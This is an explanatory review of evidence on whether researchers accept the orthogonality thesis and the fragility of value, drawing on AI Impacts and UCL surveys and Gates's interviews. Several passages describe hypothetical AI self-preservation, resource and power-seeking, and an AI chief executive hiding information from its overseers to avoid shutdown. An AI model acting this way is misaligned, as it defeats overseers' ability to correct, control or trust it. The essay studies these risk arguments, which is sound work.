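# Do AI Researchers and Philosophers Accept the Orthogonality Thesis and the Fragility of Value? The Evidence and How to Measure It

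## What the two claims say, and what counts as accepting them

The orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value are two claims about the goals of very capable artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. The fragility of value is the claim that the future could lose most of its worth if powerful agents pursue goals that miss even part of what people care about. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have used both claims as premises since around 2010.

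It is hard to find out how many experts accept the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value, because each name covers several claims of very different strength. A researcher who calls the orthogonality thesis obvious may agree on every point of substance with a colleague who calls it false.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which possible agents can fall almost anywhere. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might master physics, engineering and human psychology, and use all of that knowledge to make paperclips. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimals of pi forever.

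"Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. It does not include choosing one's ends wisely, so a philosopher who thinks some aims are irrational in themselves can still accept the thesis. Bostrom holds that the thesis could be true even if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The thesis does exclude the convergence claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would all come to share the same goals, usually moral ones.

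Bostrom hedges the thesis with "in principle" and "more or less", which leaves room for exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on Bostrom's later book, also stresses the words "could be", since the supposition is that someone could program an AI with stable, overriding final goals, not that anyone will. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that a logically possible combination of goal and intelligence is not necessarily easy to build, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence.

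Strong orthogonality goes further. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains it with a thought experiment. Aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble with this. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan yields and look for plans with a high yield, and they would remember to grow food in the meantime. If minds can do all that for pay, the reasoning goes, some mind could do it simply because it wants paperclips. The weak form of the thesis stops there: such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. On the strong form, the agent also needs no twist or blind spot to keep it going, and pursuing paperclips adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of making them. (Goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of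 apples on a table both even and odd, don't count against it.)

Strong orthogonality could be false while the weak form is true. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only if a mental defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the same defect made it worse at planning. Paperclip maximisers would then be possible, but they would be less intelligent than agents without the defect.

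In the comments under the Arbital article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who also originated the fragility claim, proposed a test for the thesis. The thesis would hold if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with equal resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Yudkowsky gave the thesis a 99% probability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (someone who works mainly on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend), had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. Christiano thought 99% was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though "very likely" seemed fair at that level.

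A survey respondent who disagrees with strong orthogonality may be more worried about AI than those who agree with it. Christiano, who doubted it, expected that if some goals are harder to build into an efficient mind, promoting human values is more likely to be one of them than making paperclips. The disadvantage might be small. Christiano sketched a race between two projects in which luck typically shifts each one's productivity by a factor of two, and a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

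### Possible minds and trained systems

A third claim, often given the same name, is that goals and intelligence are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a system is gives you no information about its goals. Combined with the premise that only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, this claim implies that an AI picked at random is almost certain to be hostile.

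Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much work on AI risk) of switching between these claims. Cooper says that when challenged, they defend only the possibility of a hostile superintelligence, which hardly anyone denies, but in conversation they rely on a stronger claim, either that hostile AI is reasonably likely or that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other. Cooper partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many people hear as "uncorrelated".

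To see how common the confusion was, Cooper ran two online polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. Both polls are weak evidence because the samples were tiny, some respondents to the first may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and an early comment under the second called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably steered later votes. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be about independence.

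Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that experts do not infer from orthogonality alone that alignment is hard, and he doubted that many others do. Another reader answered that, until reading Cooper's post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

Byrnes also made a distinction that helps settle the matter more than the polls do. Byrnes accepts something like "no statistical relationship" across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks it much less likely that an AI written by human programmers will have a goal drawn at random. Whether intelligence and goals are independent depends on which population of systems is considered. Programmers aim for particular goals and train systems on human data, so the systems people actually build could be very different from the population of possible minds. Bostrom's own paper fits this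 reading, since it says that an AI with a simple goal such as paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which implies that some goals are likelier than others.

Other writers define the thesis differently or criticize it. *Orthogonality is expensive* separates orthogonality in design, where engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Jessica Taylor calls orthogonality a bad metaphor and finds Bostrom's formulation ambiguous. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a deliberately narrower thesis in steps, first for agents that could exist in our universe and then for agents that humans could build. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital article, Geraschenko (2016) complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when its supporters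 defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it.

That complaint is fair against loose uses of the thesis but too harsh on strong orthogonality, which is neither trivial nor a forecast about the systems companies will build. At least three claims are involved, and the independence claim is incomplete unless it specifies which systems it covers.

Many people accept one version of the orthogonality thesis and reject another. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, but rejects what he calls the practically relevant version. He offers a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead: goals and intelligence can be separated, but separating them normally takes effort, and learning has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection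 Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts "logical" orthogonality but denies the "empirical" kind, arguing that agents devoted to a petty goal would lose out to agents that value intelligence itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also allows that an agent could in theory pursue any goal, but treats a complete separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic, because evolved creatures learn what they need to know to survive and flourish. If a survey offered only "agree" and "disagree", someone who held any of these three views could honestly choose either answer.

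### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky (2009) opens *Value is Fragile* with the strongest form of the claim, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and from the standards by which people revise them.

The best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition would search for the best experience it could have, then replay it until the end of time. Nothing in its goals would count the repetition as a loss. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not produce this dislike. An agent has to try new things to find better options, but most possible optimisers would explore only while it was useful and then settle on the best option found, whereas people want novelty for its own sake.

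Yudkowsky gives two more examples of the same kind. One mind pursues the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, and does not care whether the discovery or the friend is real. Another makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the second kind of mind is possible.

Complexity of value is the separate claim that what people care about has no short description. Neither complexity nor fragility implies the other. A long novel is complex but survives the loss of a page, and a PIN is simple but fails if one digit is wrong. So a person can believe that human values have no short description and still expect a future that got most of them right to be mostly good. Yudkowsky holds that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

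The examples are more persuasive than the opening claim. If they work, they show that certain single losses would be disastrous, but not that a good future needs human values in detail. *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay Yudkowsky published the same month, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important qualities to keep, and suggests that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few. If so, a few parts of value are critical and the rest can vary a good deal. A respondent could therefore accept the boredom example and reject the opening claim.

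It also matters whose values the fragility claim is about. Lumpenspace concedes much of the case that human values are fragile but doubts that value in general is fragile, because minds unlike ours might also produce beauty and understanding.

The prediction that AI systems will fail to learn human values is separate from both complexity and fragility. It is about training, so someone can accept fragility but reject the prediction, arguing that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing pick up even the subtle parts of human values. Anyone who asks about the prediction also has to say what "learn" means, because a system may be able to describe boredom perfectly and predict what will bore people without minding repetition itself. Yudkowsky's thought experiments concern what a mind pursues, regardless of what it knows.

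We may also be likely to hit a narrow target. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go, starts from the premise that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve, but denies that great futures must therefore be very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

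### Instrumental convergence and the risk of catastrophe

People often conflate both claims with instrumental convergence, which concerns an agent's means, while orthogonality concerns its ends. Instrumental convergence says that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because some things help with almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, unless the extra checking had some drawback for the AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formulates the thesis about power as a default tendency: instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals would seek power.

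Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together support caution. If a very intelligent system might have almost any goal, and most goals give it a reason to gather power, its makers should not be extremely confident in advance that it won't. Justifying a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe also requires assuming that the system will have long-range goals and enough power to defeat human resistance, and that its developers will fail both to give it the right goals and to notice the failure in time.

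Neither main claim entails catastrophe by itself. Orthogonality could be true even if developers reliably instil the goals they intend, and value could be fragile even if nobody ever hands the future to a single powerful optimiser. Each claim is also less worrying if the other is false. If every intelligent agent came to care about what people care about, fragility would be harmless, and if near misses were good enough, the variety of possible goals would be less alarming.

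Yudkowsky's own case has more parts. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, which readers quoted in comments on Cooper's post, he listed first orthogonality, then instrumental convergence, then the chance that AI systems gain abilities very quickly. One reader objected that these premises show only that AI will not necessarily share human goals, not how likely it is to share them. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky immediately added that there were further reasons why the problem might be hard.

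Someone's estimate of AI risk is therefore a poor guide to what they think of either claim. Aaronson, who accepts orthogonality in principle, gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Lumpenspace rejects strong orthogonality but does not expect peaceful coexistence with superintelligent machines.

### Four things "acceptance" can mean

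Accepting one of these claims can mean thinking it is true, thinking the argument for it is valid, thinking the problem it raises is important, or acting on it. A person can do any of these without doing the others.

People can accept a claim while doubting most of the arguments for it. Christiano thought a relaxed version of orthogonality very likely but found only one argument for it robust, the one from idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and he noted that this argument does not address efficiency. People can also accept that an argument is valid and reject its conclusion. In the strict sense, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so a reader could call Yudkowsky's case valid but reject its conclusion by denying that AI systems will gain abilities quickly. Respondents who aren't logicians may instead take "valid" to mean "convincing".

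Judging whether a claim is important is also different from judging whether it is true. Christiano told Yudkowsky that their disagreement about orthogonality did not matter much. Cooper thinks the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance, and adds that it could still be false.

A person's job is even weaker evidence of whether they accept the claims. When Aaronson declined to accept the practical version of orthogonality, he was spending the year at OpenAI working on ways to make its systems safer, including methods for marking text as machine-written. Anyone who counted safety researchers as believers would have wrongly included him. Someone may also find both claims true and alarming but stay in an unrelated job because they lack funding or don't know where to start.

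Surveys can separate these attitudes only if they cover each one separately. A survey item is a question or statement with its answer options. Many items use an agreement scale, on which respondents choose one of, say, five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The middle point is hard to interpret here because someone who has never heard of the orthogonality thesis might choose it, and so might someone who knows the thesis well, accepts it for possible minds and rejects it for trained systems.

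The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. If researchers invite 1,000 people, 150 reply and 90 of those agree, the response rate is 15% and 60% of respondents agree. Agreement among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on what the other 850 think.

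## Large surveys of machine learning authors

No large survey appears to have directly asked machine learning researchers whether the orthogonality thesis is true or whether value is fragile. The closest question is in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that the Berkeley research group AI Impacts began in 2016. Respondents read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that overlaps with both claims, then say whether it points at an important problem.

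*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the series with other surveys of AI experts, and none of those it describes comes closer to measuring acceptance of either thesis. The others covered when advanced AI will arrive, whether its effects will be good, and how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2022 survey, for example, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone could agree because they fear a faulty missile-warning system, without having any view about the goals of intelligent agents.

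### Who took part

AI Impacts surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for its 2016 and 2022 editions. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 did not work, and received 2,778 responses from the rest, or 15%. Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions, so about half of them answered the Russell item.

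The 2016 edition had a somewhat higher response rate, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but its samples were much smaller. Its question on how much priority safety research deserves received 167 answers, compared with 1,329 in 2023.

The survey was run again in 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in *FAQ* (2025) that the 2024 results were coming soon, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the newest published answers are three years old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that compares the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, still uses the 2023 survey for the human answers.

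### Russell's argument

In the passage, written in 2014, Russell sets consciousness aside and discusses the quality of an AI system's decisions. A high-quality decision has high expected utility, meaning that its likely outcomes score well on the system's utility function, a numerical measure of how well each outcome meets the system's objective. Russell then raises two problems. The first is that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to define precisely. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

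In the rest of the passage, Russell argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. He compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

If an AI system's objective omits something people value, they can end up worse off as the system gets better at achieving it. Suppose a system manages a valley of 100 hectares, with x hectares of wheat and y hectares of woodland, so that x + y = 100. Its objective counts only the wheat, but the people who live there want both, and the valley's worth to them is x × y. The best outcome for them is 50 hectares of each, worth 2,500. A clumsy system that manages to plant only 60 hectares of wheat leaves 40 of woodland, and the valley is worth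 2,400. A better system plants 90 hectares of wheat, and the worth falls to 900. A perfect one plants all 100, which leaves no woodland and reduces the valley's worth to zero.

This result depends on wheat and woodland competing for the same land. If the trees grew on a mountainside where wheat cannot grow, maximising wheat would give the system no reason to clear them for planting. Russell's point about instrumental convergence would still apply, because a system that keeps looking for more resources may eventually find a use for the mountainside too, perhaps by felling the trees for fuel.

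It also depends on multiplying the two quantities. Suppose the valley's worth is √x + √y instead. The best split is still 50 and 50, which now scores about 14.1, while an all-wheat valley scores 10. The system behaves as before and the woodland still vanishes, but people keep about 71% of the best they could have had. So Russell's reasoning about variables can explain why something people care about gets driven to zero, but not how much of the total value is lost, which is what the fragility of value is a claim about. Russell says only that the outcome "may be highly undesirable", which is milder than Yudkowsky's opening claim.

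Russell's argument assumes orthogonality without stating it. The argument works only if the system in the valley would keep maximising wheat even if it knew that the inhabitants love the woods. Someone who holds the convergence claim would deny that a sufficiently intelligent system would do this. But Russell needs only a modest version of the thesis, that a very capable system can keep an objective that leaves something out. He doesn't need almost every goal to be possible, let alone strong orthogonality.

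The remark that human values are hard to pin down is close to the complexity of value, but not the same. Values could be hard to pin down even if they had a short description, because nobody has found it or because people disagree about what it is.

The passage therefore combines claims about how hard values are to specify, what capable systems will seek, and omitted variables, all of which rest on an unstated assumption about goals. AI Impacts then asks a single question about the whole passage: "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Respondents cannot accept one part and reject another, and AI Impacts does not ask them whether any of it is true.

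### What researchers answered

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full answers to this question and to two follow-ups comparing the problem with others in AI.

| Importance (1,322 answers) | Value of working on it today (1,321 answers) | Difficulty (1,274 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a real problem: 5% | Much less valuable: 8% | Much easier: 3% |
| Not an important problem: 9% | Less valuable: 22% | Easier: 10% |
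| Moderately important: 32% | As valuable: 39% | As hard: 30% |
| Very important: 41% | More valuable: 22% | Harder: 36% |
| Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much more valuable: 9% | Much harder: 21% |

In total, 86% gave one of the three "yes" answers on importance, but this figure doesn't measure acceptance of orthogonality or fragility. An engineer who has seen a recommendation system maximize clicks at its users' expense could call the problem very important without having any opinion about superintelligence. A believer in convergence might also call it very important, because they expect systems to be dangerous for a while before becoming wise. Conversely, a researcher who accepts every step of the argument might call the problem unimportant because the systems involved seem a century away. The answer options also lean slightly towards "yes", with three positive answers,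 two negative ones and no "don't know".

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". In this argument, AI systems that do most research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% gave the argument more than a 60% chance, 24% about an even chance and 47% a chance of 40% or less. If AI Impacts had asked about Russell's argument in this way, the answers would be much better evidence of whether respondents accept the two claims.

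The 5% who answered "not a real problem" are probably the most useful figure for orthogonality. Anyone confident that intelligence brings good goals with it would have a strong reason to choose that answer, so the figure is weak evidence that few respondents are that confident. It provides little evidence about how many hold the convergence claim less confidently, and even less about fragility, since a problem can be real and important even if near misses preserve most of what people value.

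In follow-up questions, 57% thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents disagreed about its priority, with 31% considering it more valuable to work on than other problems and 30% considering it less valuable.

The first edition of the survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), used the same wording. About two thirds of its respondents called the problem at least moderately important, compared with 86% in 2023. The share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose from a third to 70%.

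Much of the change seems to have come before ChatGPT and the rapid progress around it. Grace and colleagues report that respondents rated the problem as more important in 2022 than in 2016, and the 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT's release. On a separate question, the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70%. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, so expectations that advanced AI was getting closer don't explain the change. Perhaps more researchers had heard the argument and got used to it, or newcomers to a fast-growing field took it more seriously. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and neither would mean that researchers had changed their minds about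 orthogonality.

### What AI systems will be like in 2043

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked between 649 and 667 respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The January 2024 preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) gives several of the percentages. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81% that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69% that some would often surprise people.

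Respondents judged "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits, and it was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance.

The answer on unexpected methods fits Russell's argument well, because a system that optimises an incomplete objective is dangerous partly through solutions its designers did not foresee. But it leaves orthogonality open, since a system with excellent goals could also reach them in unexpected ways.

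Respondents' answers about power-seeking are harder to reconcile with Russell's argument. His passage includes the premise that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources. More than half of respondents rated the problem very important or higher, yet the typical respondent thought it less than 50% likely that even some leading systems in 2043 would seek power. Respondents may have thought that systems in 2043 would not be capable enough, or that developers would train the tendency out of them, and acquiring computing resources is not quite the same as seeking power. But the simplest explanation is that many people who found Russell's problem important did not accept every premise in the passage. If so, the importance rating is a poor measure of agreement with any one premise, including the unstated one.

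In another part of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Two of the scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. Ranked by extreme concern, a powerful system causing a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right" came seventh, behind dangers such as misinformation and authoritarian control. Powerful systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can worry people because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and that the answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

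### The University College London survey

A larger survey by researchers at University College London gives a very different impression. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers on an online preprint archive and analysed 4,260 completed responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analyses the data further, focusing on 3,718 people's answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

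The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% and existential risk for 3.4%, so these two categories together cover at most 7.4% of the answers.

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The first point is reasonable as a description of what researchers think of first, and an open question has the great advantage of not suggesting an answer. The second goes too far, because people who can name only one worry must leave out the others, however seriously they take them. The finding that 3.4% name existential risk as their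 main worry is consistent with 54% calling Russell's problem at least very important, just as few people would name house fires as their greatest fear although most would call fire safety important.

Answers to the open question provide almost no evidence about whether respondents accept the two claims. One respondent, whose answer the team classified as being about malicious use, wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue but about how people use much stupider systems for their own benefit. That is a judgement about which danger is more pressing. The respondent could still believe that a superintelligence might have any goal, but that nobody will build one soon.

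About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with broad human-level abilities) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Around 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Part of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about how capable AI will become rather than what goals a capable AI could have. None of the survey's questions show how much of it is about goals.

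### The dispute over bias and framing

The 2023 Expert Survey made headlines in January 2024 because half of the respondents who received its main extinction question put the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Critics thought the survey had inflated the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections, several of which are also relevant to the Russell item.

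Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others objected that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answered that at least one survey ought to establish whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern,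 and that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

Van Erven's objection does not apply to the Russell item, which describes a mechanism in some detail. Dietterich's applies in a different form, because respondents read a well-known scientist's case for concern, with no opposing reply, and then say whether it points to an important problem. Some of them had probably never considered the argument. A counterargument of similar length might have lowered the 86%, but AI Impacts has not tested this.

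O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the survey treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. This criticism applies better to the forecasts than to the Russell item, which requires no forecast. Even for the forecasts it is somewhat unfair, since Grace and colleagues report the spread of answers at length and warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide to what will happen.

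Critics also worry about who chose to answer. AI Impacts tried to reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions. It paid respondents $50 each, sent several reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The team also looked up public information on samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, as Mitchell had suspected, though seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes.

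These checks are better than those available for most surveys of researchers, but they compare careers and demographics, not opinions. Two non-respondents with the same job and the same number of citations may disagree about Russell's argument.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's strongest evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI risk, yet their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. It is therefore unlikely that worried researchers produced the headline figure by volunteering in large numbers. Two tables in the journal paper's appendix conflict, however. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34%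 of those who had thought little. In the other, the median for those who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Wherever the mistake lies, it does not affect Grace's main point. But the paper has no similar breakdown for the Russell item, so readers cannot check whether respondents who had thought little about the subject found the problem as important as others did.

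Grace also compares the two surveys' response rates, giving 15% for her own and 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for theirs because they divide the 7,595 people who started the survey by the 99,516 they invited, whereas Grace's figure matches the 4,260 responses they analysed. Counting only people who finished gives 5% for the London survey and 14% for Grace's. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. But in both surveys, the great majority of invited researchers did not respond.

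The forecasts provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close, with occupations first if anything. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this 69-year gap as evidence that framing strongly affects expert surveys.

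Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years between the two versions of the question in all three editions and do not know the cause. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the version about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The team suggests in the 2024 preprint that thinking through specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

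A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years when respondents had to name the year for that probability, but within 34 years when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

Other changes of wording made little difference. Three versions of the extinction question, one of which specified loss of control over AI and another a limit of 100 years, produced medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. Adding research on biased AI to the examples of safety research had no detectable effect on how much respondents wanted safety research to be prioritized. AI Impacts has published results for only one wording of the Russell item, so we don't know whether different wording would change the 86% figure.

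## Interviews and small surveys that asked researchers for their reasons

The AI Impacts surveys had respondents rate Russell's problem but gave them no chance to explain their ratings. Two smaller projects asked researchers more about what they believe and why. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Severin Field later turned objections from 42 of the transcripts into a questionnaire, which 111 people answered. Neither project asked about the orthogonality thesis or the fragility of value by name, but people's reasons for rejecting related arguments indicate whether they rejected either claim or something else.

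### How Gates ran the interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) said the first email to researchers left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. The typical interviewee was a man of about 30 at a university, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students.

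Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked interviewees about their hopes and worries about AI, then asked when, if ever, AI might be able to replace people in every job, and then presented two arguments.

The first argument was that very intelligent AI "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", to which Gates added "and this is dangerous". Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to translate such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and Gates suggested this might still be true in future.

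The second argument was that highly intelligent systems "will have an incentive" to stop people from shutting them off or limiting how they pursue their goals, and that this too is dangerous. In the example, the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave some information out of the memo.

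The second argument is a version of instrumental convergence. The first is closer to the two main claims but not equivalent to either. It assumes, as Russell does, that a very capable system can pursue something other than what people want. The word "exactly" makes the first half of the argument easy to accept, since few engineers expect any system to match their intentions perfectly. Whether a small mismatch is dangerous depends partly on how much power the system has and partly on how much of what people value would survive the mismatch. The fragility thesis is about the second of these factors.

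Most interviewees were reacting on the spot. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates (2022) says in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of the conference authors had not thought much about what AI would be like in 50 years or more. The interviews also took place months before ChatGPT's release, so the same people might answer differently now.

### Counting who accepted the arguments

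Gates's team read the transcripts and tagged each response. They counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, whatever else that person said.

| | Systems will miss what designers intended | Systems will resist shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

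At least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid, since 58 called it invalid and only 40 never called it valid. The true number may be higher, because the 40 include anyone who gave only an uncertain or unusual answer. At least 15 people called the shutdown argument both valid and invalid.

Whether most of the researchers accepted the first argument depends on how their answers are counted. Under the team's rule, 58% of the 95 people who answered accepted it. If the team had instead counted anyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, 61% would have rejected it. At most 37 people (39%) called it valid without ever calling it invalid.

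Someone could honestly say both if they agree that systems will fail to do what their designers intend but deny that this is dangerous, or if they accept the argument for some kinds of AI and reject it for others. They might also have changed their mind, since Gates often replied to objections. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AI able to replace all human workers would never exist, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. A single yes or no for each person doesn't show which of these happened.

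It also doesn't show how strongly people resisted. In the June talk, Gates said that researchers were much less agreeable about the shutdown argument than about the earlier questions, partly because it implied that things might be very dangerous. Yet in the final count, 55 people called each argument valid, and slightly fewer people never accepted the shutdown argument than never accepted the other one. The talk covered only the 86 interviews in Gates's main study, but the other 11 are too few to explain much of the difference. It seems more likely that many people accepted the shutdown argument reluctantly, after much discussion.

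Academics who accepted one argument did not reliably accept the other. Of the 68 who responded to both, 44% called both valid at some point, which is a generous standard for acceptance.

The tagging was fairly rough. One person did most of it with Gates's help, neither worked blind, and Gates did not check all the tags. The conversations were long and full of half-agreement, so another reader might have tagged many answers differently. Even a random sample of 95 people would also have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The five recommended researchers, who Gates says had thought about alignment an unusual amount, are a smaller problem. If all five accepted the first argument, excluding them would lower its support only from 58% to 56%.

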